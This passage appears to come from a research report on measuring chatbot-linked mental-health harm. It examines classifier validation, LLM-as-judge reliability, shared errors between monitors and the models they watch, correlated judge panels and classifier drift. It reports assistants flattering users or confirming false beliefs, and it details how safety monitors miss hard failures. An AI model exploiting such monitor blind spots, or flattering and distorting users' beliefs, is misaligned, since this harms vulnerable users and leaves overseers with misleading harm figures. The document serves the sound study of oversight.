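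| Bloom and colleagues | 171,468 phone entries | Staff who read the same entries | 86% | About 0.7% |
| Lho and colleagues, suicide risk | Sentences completed by 882 patients | Questionnaire | About 69% | About 22% |
| Lho and colleagues, depression | Sentences completed by 1,064 patients | Questionnaire | About 90% | About 46% |
| Ernala and colleagues, psychiatrists' selection | Posts by 29 people | Clinical diagnosis | 75% | 89% |

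False positive rates are below 1% in the two comparisons with readers and above 20% in the others. Much of that gap arises because most phone entries have nothing to do with mental health and are easy to rule out. The recall of 100% is uncertain because it is based on only six cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%.

The better evidence comes from within single studies. Ernala and colleagues' third model matched the psychiatrists' selection well but matched the diagnoses no better than chance. In Bloom and colleagues' study, readers could correctly identify a joke about suicide without learning anything about the writer's history.

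None of these studies tested a classifier against later events. Bloom and colleagues write that it is unknown which kinds of suicidal language, if any, predict short-term risk, and that some crises may pass without the person typing anything about suicide. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* reports that suicidal thoughts vary during the day and can lead to an attempt within minutes. This makes prediction even harder. The paper also reports that 1.7 million people in the US attempted suicide in 2022 and 49,000 died. Thoughts, attempts and deaths differ so much in frequency that a correct count of one gives little information about the others. Even if OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is exactly right about what users write, it may not show how many of them will attempt suicide.

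### Automated judges of chatbot safety

Other researchers use language models to judge whether a chatbot responded well to a person in distress. This is easier because the model doesn't have to infer the person's condition.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, validated GPT-4o as a judge for VERA-MH, a safety test developed at the mental health company Spring Health. They had language models play users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians employed by the company rated each conversation on five aspects, such as whether the chatbot recognised the risk and directed the user to human help. The clinicians' chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.77, and GPT-4o's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

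Four judging models had a recall of 77% to 85% for the most serious rating, "high potential for harm", which is lower than these scores might suggest. They missed between about one in seven and one in four of the clinicians' most serious ratings. GPT-4o also gave the most serious rating in about 6% of its comparisons with clinicians who had considered the chatbot's behaviour acceptable. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so 21.8% of GPT-4o's ratings were "high potential for harm", compared with 23.9% of the clinicians' ratings.

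The clinicians' judgments were also an imperfect standard. When two clinicians disagreed, it was most often because one saw best practice where the other saw high potential for harm. OpenAI's clinicians had similar trouble agreeing on which responses were desirable.

Bentley and colleagues used simulated users with assigned risk levels, which gave them a rare chance to test how well clinicians can infer a person's risk from a transcript. The clinicians' ratings matched the assigned level 72% of the time, and were too low in 53 of the 59 mismatches. The models simulating the users may have portrayed the risk too mildly, or the clinicians may have missed signs that were there. In either case, a classifier that agreed perfectly with the clinicians would have underestimated the assigned risk.

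A smaller study by Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, looked at replies to people with psychosis. The researchers rewrote 16 published case descriptions as messages from users and collected replies from four models. Two people judged each of the 64 replies on seven yes-or-no questions developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their independent judgements had a kappa of 0.80. Three language models also judged the replies, and their kappa with the settled answers ranged from 0.56 for Kimi K2 to 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A majority vote of the three models did no better than Gemini alone.

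Narrow questions probably helped models agree with people. Reese and colleagues cite earlier work that found very little agreement, and they suspect its ten-point scale and overly broad criteria were the cause. Clio also rates conversations on a scale using a broad criterion, how "concerning" they are, though its scale has only five points.

Even precise questions can conflict. Reese and colleagues mark a reply down for challenging a delusion, because a challenge may lead the user to look for more evidence to support it. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues count a misperception that the assistant leaves unchallenged as moderate reality distortion potential. A reply that sympathised with the user's fear without taking a position on its cause could pass the first test and fail the second. High agreement with human raters can't resolve this, because each group of raters follows its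 own definition.

### How chats differ from notes and posts

Inferring a person's condition is easier from hospital notes than from chats. The clinician who writes a note has examined the patient and often states a conclusion, so a model that finds "denies suicidal thoughts" only has to extract a professional's judgement. Good results on notes would therefore be weak evidence that a model can reach that judgement itself from a user's messages.

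Social media posts may instead reveal less about a person than chats do. People write posts for an audience, while many users tell a chatbot things they wouldn't publish. Chats are also longer and include follow-up questions, which may lead users to explain what they mean. A classifier that reads chats may therefore have much better evidence than the models in Ernala and colleagues' study, in which patients seldom mentioned their illness. Bloom and colleagues' data were private, but they included only what the adolescents typed, not the replies.

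Longer conversations can also make the evidence harder to find. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who explained a private code in which shapes, symbols and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier did not flag the messages. A person or model would have needed the earlier explanation to understand them.

Schizophrenia usually lasts for years, so a diagnosis made months before or after a post is still relevant. But some problems linked to chatbots develop over a few days or weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can occur even when neither the user nor the chatbot writes anything overtly unsafe. A questionnaire used to test a classifier for these problems would have to cover the same period as the conversations.

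### Searching psychiatric records for harm linked to chatbots

Researchers can also start from patients instead of transcripts. In a study described in Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings suggested by ChatGPT. The records contained more than 10 million notes about the 53,974 patients seen between September 2022 and June 2025. The group found 181 notes with these terms, about 126 patients.

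Two researchers read these notes independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. They judged the notes of 38 patients compatible with harm from using a chatbot. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

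The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the records. OpenAI published the same percentage for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this is a coincidence. The Danish figure covers many kinds of harm over almost three years among people already receiving psychiatric care, while OpenAI's covers all ChatGPT users in one week.

The Danish figure isn't a prevalence estimate. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so a case could appear only if someone brought the subject up and a clinician wrote it down. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients may also mention the chatbot but not what they told it. The search would have missed notes that named only another product, and people who never reached psychiatric care. The figure could also overstate the harm chatbots caused, because a patient's delusion might have developed in the same way without one.

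The records add information that a conversation seldom contains, because the clinicians who wrote them had met the patients and could see whether their condition had worsened. Classifiers and record searches also miss different people. A classifier may overlook someone who seems calm in every chat and is later admitted to hospital, while a record search misses someone who describes a crisis to ChatGPT and never sees a doctor. If both methods showed a rise in delusions linked to chatbots, the evidence would be stronger than if only one did, though media coverage could make both patients and clinicians mention chatbots more often.

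### California's measurement requirement

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, makes the choice of reference standard a legal question. It applies to companies whose chatbots can meet a user's social needs. This definition may include general assistants. The companies must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law does not define.

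The public will learn little about these measurements from the reports that the law requires. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued and what protocols they have for suicidal thoughts. The reports may not include anything else, such as prevalence estimates or error rates. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts occurred and to undergo regular third-party audits.

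The number of referrals is a poor measure of prevalence. It includes referrals triggered by false positives, and a user who receives ten referrals adds ten to the total. A company that improved its classifier's recall would report more referrals even if its users were no worse off.

The measurement needed to satisfy the clause depends on what "suicidal ideation" means. The duty to refer applies when a user *expresses* suicidal thoughts, so a company could argue that it only has to measure expression, and that a classifier tested against clinicians who read the same conversations is good enough. That test should at least use conversations from the company's own users, including some that the classifier did not flag.

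But the measurement clause mentions the ideation itself, and on this stricter reading a company would need evidence about users' actual thoughts. It could ask a random sample of users to fill in a standard questionnaire and, with their consent, compare their answers with the classifier's labels from the same days. This is feasible, since Bloom and colleagues made a similar comparison with a standard scale of suicidal thoughts, but people in crisis may be less likely to respond. Privacy is another obstacle. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, companies may have to analyse conversations and keep sensitive health information to comply with SB 243, which could conflict with their existing privacy obligations.

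On either reading, a company could hardly call an unvalidated classifier evidence-based. People injured by a breach of the law can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a court may eventually have to decide how much validation is enough.

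## Errors shared by the classifier and the model it monitors

Validation can also mislead when the classifier and the monitored model tend to make the same mistakes. The risk is greater when both come from the same family, as in the disempowerment study, where Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations mostly between people and other Claude models. If an assistant confirms a user's false belief because of a gap in its training, a classifier with similar training may label that reply as accurate.

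Two models share errors if, among cases with the same true label, one is more likely to be wrong when the other is wrong:

P(both wrong | true label) > P(first wrong | true label) × P(second wrong | true label).

The comparison has to be made among conversations with the same true label, because two accurate classifiers agree on most cases just by being right. Suppose two classifiers each miss 20% of harmful conversations. Together they miss 4% of harmful conversations if their errors are independent, and 20% if they always miss the same ones. Each classifier's recall is 80% either way, so testing them separately can't reveal the difference.

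The monitored model's replies contain judgements. For example, a reply that encourages someone to stop taking a medicine implies that stopping is safe. If stopping is unsafe, a classifier that labels the reply harmless makes the same error. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of clinical uses, describes the same mechanism, in which a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text because models in that family systematically fail to recognise the errors in it.

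### Recall on easy and hard failures

When a classifier shares errors with the model it monitors, its recall is lowest where that model fails. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of an assistant's overt failures, such as a reply that gives a suicidal user a method, but only 30% of failures that look reasonable, such as a reply that agrees with a plausible but false belief about an illness.

| | Easy failures | Hard failures | Overall recall |
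|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 90% | 10% | 88.5% |
| Real conversations | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

The company would report the recall from its validation set, 88.5%, but the classifier finds only 62.5% of real failures. If there are 1,000 real failures, it flags 625. Dividing 625 by 0.885 gives a corrected estimate of 706, which is still 29% too low.

Real failures could easily include a higher proportion of hard cases than a validation set does, because people who compile test cases tend to pick clear examples, and a company that trains its assistant to avoid recognisable failures is left with those that are harder to recognise. This can also distort comparisons between assistants. If a competitor's assistant also produced 1,000 failures but only 10% of them were hard for this classifier, the classifier would flag 885 of them, and the competitor's assistant would appear to fail about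 40% more often.

Some evidence supports such a split in recall. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that language-model judges were unreliable at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and more reliable on overt harms such as violence.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured the mechanism more directly. Six models answered questions in maths, reasoning, business and finance, and three annotators checked each of the 1,200 answers against a solution written by a person. Five of the models then judged whether the answers were correct. The table shows how closely three of these judges agreed with the annotators (1 is perfect agreement), separating questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had answered incorrectly.

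| Judge | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered incorrectly | Incorrectly, but judge received the human solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

An overall score would obscure this problem, because a capable judge answers most questions correctly. GPT-4o's overall agreement was 0.48. Yi 1.5 34B did not follow the pattern and did about equally badly on both sets of questions.

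Giving the judge a human-written solution largely solved the problem, but giving GPT-4o its own solution hardly helped on the questions it had got wrong (0.24). A company could do something similar for some harms, for example by giving its classifier reliable information on medicines. But nobody can write a reference answer on whether a particular user's partner is manipulative.

### How similar models' mistakes are

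Choosing a classifier from another company would help if different companies' models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards where models answer thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

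When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among the 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

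The chance figures make the overlap look somewhat more surprising than it is. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people taking the same test would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts. The cause of a shared mistake makes little difference for measurement, however, because the second model doesn't catch the first one's error whether the two share it through similar training or because the question is misleading.

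Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for scoring the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of models stronger than the judge, because the judge sometimes marked their correct answers as wrong. An old, cheap classifier that monitors a much better assistant could therefore produce extra false positives, so the classifier's errors do not always make harm look rarer.

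Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement on a question is the sum, over all the options, of the product of the probabilities that the two models give to each option. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose that on four-option questions, two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 80%. Chance agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, the similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models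 would, and 1 means that they behave identically.

Goel and colleagues had nine language-model judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of the correlation arises because accurate models both resemble a good judge and deserve high scores, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

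Models' mistakes also became more similar as the models became more capable. Better classifiers should make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of the failures they miss may be ones the assistant can't recognise either.

### Preference for a model's own answers

A judge can also overrate a related model's replies because of their style. For example, it may give higher scores to replies with short paragraphs and a warm tone, whether or not the content is correct. Rewriting a reply in another style would remove this bias but not a shared error, since a false claim that the judge can't detect would stay in the rewritten text.

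In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a preference can pass from one model to another through training data. They trained copies of a small model on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those three models judge the copies against one another. Their score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate under the judge that wrote its training data exceeds its average win rate under that judge and one other. A copy that wins 62% of comparisons under its own judge and 38% under the other would score 24%, because 62% is 24% above the average of 50%.

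| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini models. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it does not occur with every pair of models. The judges could not reliably identify which answers came from the copies trained on their own data. In a separate test, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, so about half of the bias in that test came from style.

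Self-preference may also be justified, because a strong model's own answer is often the better one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, knowledge and coding questions with known answers to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. When exactly one of two maths answers was right and a judge preferred its own, the two best judges were correct about 95% to 97% of the time. Models that were good at a task were also good at judging answers to it.

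When Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to maths questions that it had got wrong and another model had got right, it preferred its own answer 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answers when they were wrong. This bias matters for measuring harm because a failure rate depends only on the replies that were wrong. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the bias.

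Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned whether this is self-preference. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge preferred it. A judge that favours its own work should prefer the replacement much less often. By this measure, self-preference was no longer statistically significant in about half of the earlier experiments they repeated. For Llama-3.1-8B on a reading test, it fell from 33.5% to −7.6%. Some judges kept a clear bias. For example, Gemma-2-9B's self-preference on open-ended questions fell only from 43.5% to 22.9%.

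Roytburg and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent self-preference is uncertainty on questions that are difficult for the judge. This is more reassuring for comparisons between models than for harm figures, because a judge that accepts wrong answers to difficult questions, whoever wrote them, has low recall on those questions. Replacing the classifier with a competitor's would remove self-preference, but would fix low recall only if different questions were difficult for the competitor's model.

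### Whether several classifiers can replace a human

A company could run several classifiers from different developers and take a majority vote. By the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, the majority becomes more reliable with every added voter if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as

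effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes, and with a correlation of 1 they are worth one. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

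All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap.

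Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. That would do little to excuse similar errors by a harm classifier, because many hard-to-label conversations are also open to more than one reading.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the same formula to newer models. Its judges picked the better of two replies, and one of its datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains human judgements about safety.

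| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's panel, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each, general replies | 10 | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general replies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| The same three, safety data | 3 | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Six leading and five small open models, safety data | 11 | 0.25 | 3.11 |

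The three leading models come from different companies and were 91% to 93% accurate on the general replies, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On the safety data, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%. Panels that mixed leading and small models shared fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues caution that effective votes measure how much independent information a panel contains and don't predict how accurate its majority will be.

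Voting can lower recall on hard failures. Suppose three classifiers like the one in the earlier example each have a recall of 95% on easy failures and 30% on hard ones, and err independently within each kind. A majority vote raises recall on easy failures to 99% but lowers it to 22% on hard ones, because two of the three have to flag a failure that each usually misses. Overall recall on the validation set rises from 88.5% to 91.5%, so the company would think its measurement had improved, but recall on real failures falls from 62.5% to 60.4%.

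Flagging a reply when any of the three classifiers flags it would raise recall on hard failures to 66%. But it would also keep every classifier's false positives, which is a serious problem when the harm is rare.

*aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on judging the psychological safety of chatbots, argues that averaging scores from varied judges reduces random variation but does not correct for failures that all the judges miss. It also argues that including a judge that misses serious failures makes the panel's average more lenient.

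Two models can make the same errors even if their designs differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models, which wrote an explanation with each verdict, with Jev and the Decider, two models that return only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive versions of the language models repeated the errors too.

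Rao and Callison-Burch tested a two-stage system in which Jev passed uncertain cases to a language model. Even when they set the thresholds using the right answers, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The screening step in Clio and the disempowerment study may have the same limitation.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found that on every set of graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. For ratings of AI assistants' replies, agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the human labels. Part of the gap may reflect unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, since most of the judges gave lower ratings than people did on most of these sets. But a company that measured only agreement among the judges could not detect the gap.

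Some researchers check only whether the judges on a panel favour models from their own families. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy, used judges from three model families to label its data and found no systematic preference for their own families. But the three judges could treat all families equally and still miss the same subtle flattery.

### Estimating accuracy without human labels

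Statisticians can estimate the error rates of tests without knowing the true answers. Hui and Walter published the best-known method in 1980, in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) explains that the method needs at least two tests and two populations with different prevalence. A company could apply it without anyone reading conversations, by using two classifiers and treating conversations about relationships and conversations about software as the two populations.

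The method estimates the prevalence in each of two populations and the recall and false positive rate of each classifier, which makes six unknowns. In each population, the company can observe the share of conversations that both classifiers flag, the share that only the first flags and the share that only the second flags. The share that neither flags follows from these, so two populations give six independent numbers. If the error rates are the same in both populations and the errors are independent given the true label, the company can solve the six equations for the six unknowns.

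If the two classifiers share errors, the extent of the overlap adds further unknowns, and the six numbers are no longer enough. If the company assumes the errors are independent anyway, the method counts agreement on mistakes as evidence that both classifiers are right.

The method can substantially undercount failures when some are easy to detect and others are hard. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, half of them hard, and two classifiers from different developers each have a recall of 95% on easy failures and 30% on hard ones. Suppose also that neither has any false positives and that their errors are independent within each kind of failure. Each classifier flags 625 failures, and both flag the same 496 (451 easy and 45 hard). The method then estimates each classifier's recall as 496 / 625, or 79%, and the total number of failures as 787 instead of 1,000.

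A second population with the same mix of easy and hard failures would also give 79%. The data would fit the assumption of independence perfectly, so the company could not detect the mistake from the flags alone. The correlation between the two classifiers' misses in this example is 0.45, and it arises only because some failures are harder than others for both. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured a similar correlation between real judges.

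Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) calls the assumption that tests err independently questionable in many practical situations and cites evidence that estimates are biased when it fails. Researchers have developed models that allow for dependent errors. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan built one for language-model judges, and it produced better labels than standard methods on three datasets. They also proved that methods which assume independence can remain worse than the best possible method no matter how many judges are added.

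A company still has to find out how strong the dependence is. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) considers three judges and one population, where assuming that the judges' errors are independent is again enough to solve for every unknown. In a simulation, the average error in the estimated rate rose from 0.85 to 3.43 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent. When people labelled a random 10% of the cases, the average error stayed below 1 point. According to the paper, a limit on the dependence can't be worked out from the three judges' verdicts and has to come from human labels, tests with altered cases or a range that the researchers fix in advance.

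Comparing classifiers can reveal some errors even without human labels. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that disagreement between judges can prove that at least one falls short of a required accuracy. If two classifiers flag 0.1% and 0.5% of the same conversations, at least one of those rates is a wrong estimate of prevalence. Agreement doesn't prove that either classifier is accurate, because both could be wrong in the same way.

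A small number of human labels can correct a large number of automatic ones. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the classifier is no better than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The proof concerns measuring a model's accuracy, so it applies most directly to rates of bad replies.

### Labels on users and labels on replies

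Most of this evidence comes from maths, general knowledge and sentence comparison, where a judge usually errs because it lacks the knowledge to answer. A harm classifier often needs no special knowledge to recognise harm, such as an assistant calling a user a prophet, and it is given the whole conversation afterwards with a definition of the harm. A model may also write a flattering reply that it could easily identify as flattery when asked. Correlations measured on exam questions may therefore overstate how often the classifier shares the model's errors in such cases.

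On the other hand, Li and colleagues found more bias on subjective questions than on mathematical ones, and whether a reply was too agreeable is a subjective question. Most studies of self-preference asked judges to choose between two answers, while a harm classifier labels one conversation at a time, so it isn't clear how self-preference would lead a classifier to miss harmful conversations.

Shared errors should affect labels about the user less than labels about the assistant's conduct. If a user writes "I want to die tonight", the classifier can base its label on those words, however badly the assistant responds. Judging whether a reply distorted the user's view of reality is harder, because the classifier may need information that the assistant lacked. OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning is therefore less vulnerable to shared errors than Anthropic's estimate of reality distortion.

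The assistant's errors can also affect labels about users, because the classifier usually reads the assistant's replies too. If the assistant treats a veiled reference to suicide as a joke, its reply can make the classifier more likely to do the same. Giving the classifier only the user's messages would avoid this influence, but would also remove context that it sometimes needs.

Shared errors become a bigger problem when a company combines the two kinds of label, for instance to measure how often its assistant responds well to suicidal users. Suppose 1,000 users are at risk, of whom 800 say so openly and 200 only hint at it.

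| | Users | Assistant responds well | Classifier identifies the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open statements | 800 | 95% | 95% |
| Hints | 200 | 20% | 30% |

The assistant responds well to 800 of the 1,000 users, or 80%. The classifier identifies 820 users, of whom 734, or 90%, received a good response. Even if people graded all 820 responses perfectly, they would measure a failure rate of about 10% instead of 20%, because most of the users the classifier misses are ones the assistant also misunderstood.

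### Direct evidence

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) came closest to testing same-company judges on a safety question in open-ended conversation. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reply to each one. A safe reply would acknowledge that information was missing or ask for it. Each model then judged all 200 replies, including its own.

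Afrasyab adjusted for some judges being more lenient than others towards every model, but judges still rated replies from their own company's model more favourably. The effect was largest for GPT-5.5, at about 10 percentage points, and excluding each model's own judge changed which model appeared safest. The evidence is weak, however. Afrasyab calculated the p-value of 0.04 by comparing the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings. The lowest p-value this test can give is 1/24, or about 0.04, so even the strongest possible result would only just be significant.

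Afrasyab also had two independent clinicians rate 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The four judges found an appropriate response in 66% to 84% of the replies, while the stricter clinician found one in 52%. The gap could mean that all four judges overlooked the same overconfident replies. But the other clinician's figure was 70%, which is within the judges' range, so part of the gap may depend on which clinician's standard is used. Cutting messages in half also produced some artificial cases, since 14 of the 33 distinct prompts behind these replies still contained enough information to answer the question.

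Bentley and colleagues found no sign that a judge does worse when it rates conversations with its own model. In their simulated conversations about suicide, when GPT-4o was the chatbot, GPT-4o was also the judge that agreed best with the clinicians, ahead of three other models. Shared errors would tend to lower its agreement with them. The differences between the judges were small enough to be due to chance, and with only 90 conversations the study could have missed a moderate effect.

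Other studies measure how often judges miss failures but don't test why. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that, in a set of 50 replies, a sycophancy judge caught 25 of the 31 that people had considered failures, a recall of 81%. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that language-model judges had an F1 score of 0.17 at detecting hallucinations and omissions in a mental health chatbot's replies, compared with 0.54 for individual human annotators. Omissions may be especially prone to shared errors, since a model that leaves something out is unlikely to detect that it is missing. But neither result shows whether the judges would have done better on replies from an unrelated model.

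To test whether a classifier shares errors with the model it monitors, researchers would need people to read random conversations with two companies' assistants, including ones that no classifier had flagged, and identify the failures. They could then run both companies' classifiers on both sets. If each classifier missed more failures by its own company's assistant than the other classifier did, after adjusting for overall recall, that would show errors shared between models from the same company. If both missed the same failures in both sets, the errors would be shared across the industry, and switching to another company's classifier would not help.

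## Changes over time in the classifier, the users and the monitored model

A company that doesn't know how often its classifier is wrong may still be able to tell whether a harm is becoming more or less common. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too high still show whether someone has lost weight. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a language-model judge's biases cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, provided that the biases stay the same and the judge can detect at least part of the change.

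The formula for the measured rate largely supports this. If recall and the false positive rate are constant, then

change in measured rate = (recall − false positive rate) × change in prevalence.

The false flags cancel out, so the measured rate moves in the same direction as the true one, but missed cases make the change look smaller. One of Kaplan's classifiers recognised only 77% of medical answers known to be harmful, so a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as a rise of 7.7 points at most. Percentage changes are less reliable because the starting figure still includes the false flags, which is why a true halving appeared as a fall of only 24% in the earlier example.

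If the error rates change too, the formula gains two terms:

change in measured rate = (old recall − old false positive rate) × change in prevalence + new prevalence × change in recall + (1 − new prevalence) × change in false positive rate.

When a harm affects 0.1% of conversations, a change in the classifier's false positive rate shifts the measured rate of harm about 1,000 times as much as an equal change in recall. Suppose that prevalence stays at 0.1% and recall at 90%, while the false positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.10%, which is one extra mistake per 2,000 harmless conversations. The measured rate then rises by 36%, from 0.14% to 0.19%, although users are no worse off. The same extra mistakes could also hide a fall of more than half in the true rate.

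Kaplan reduced this risk by asking both versions of a model the same questions. A company that measures live conversations can't do that, because users write something different every week. Its figures can change for at least four reasons even if the harm stays the same.

| What changes | Example | Why the measured rate moves |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | The company upgrades the model or rewords the prompt | The new version makes different mistakes on the same conversations |
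| The definition | Hints at suicide now count as well as explicit statements | Different conversations count as harmful |
| The users or topics | More people use the assistant to write fiction | More conversations are of a kind that the classifier often mislabels |
| The monitored model | A new version flatters users more subtly | The classifier misses a larger share of the failures |

Freezing the classifier and its prompt prevents only the first two of these.

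### New classifiers and new definitions

The best-documented case of a changing classifier is Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, retrained the underlying model from time to time, often without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old text to find out how much this mattered.

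Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether models produce toxic text. Under the dataset's original scores, obtained before September 2020, 21,744 of the openings were toxic. When they rescored the same openings in February 2023, only 11,676 were, so the scoring service must have changed.

Rescoring also altered comparisons between models. The Helm leaderboard had scored each model's output around the time it added the model, so different versions of Perspective API had rated different models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, when the leaderboard was only about six months old. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes in the ranking, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

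Rescoring doesn't show which version was right. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model because an early version had rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. If the newer version made fewer such mistakes, its scores were more accurate, but they still weren't comparable with the old ones.

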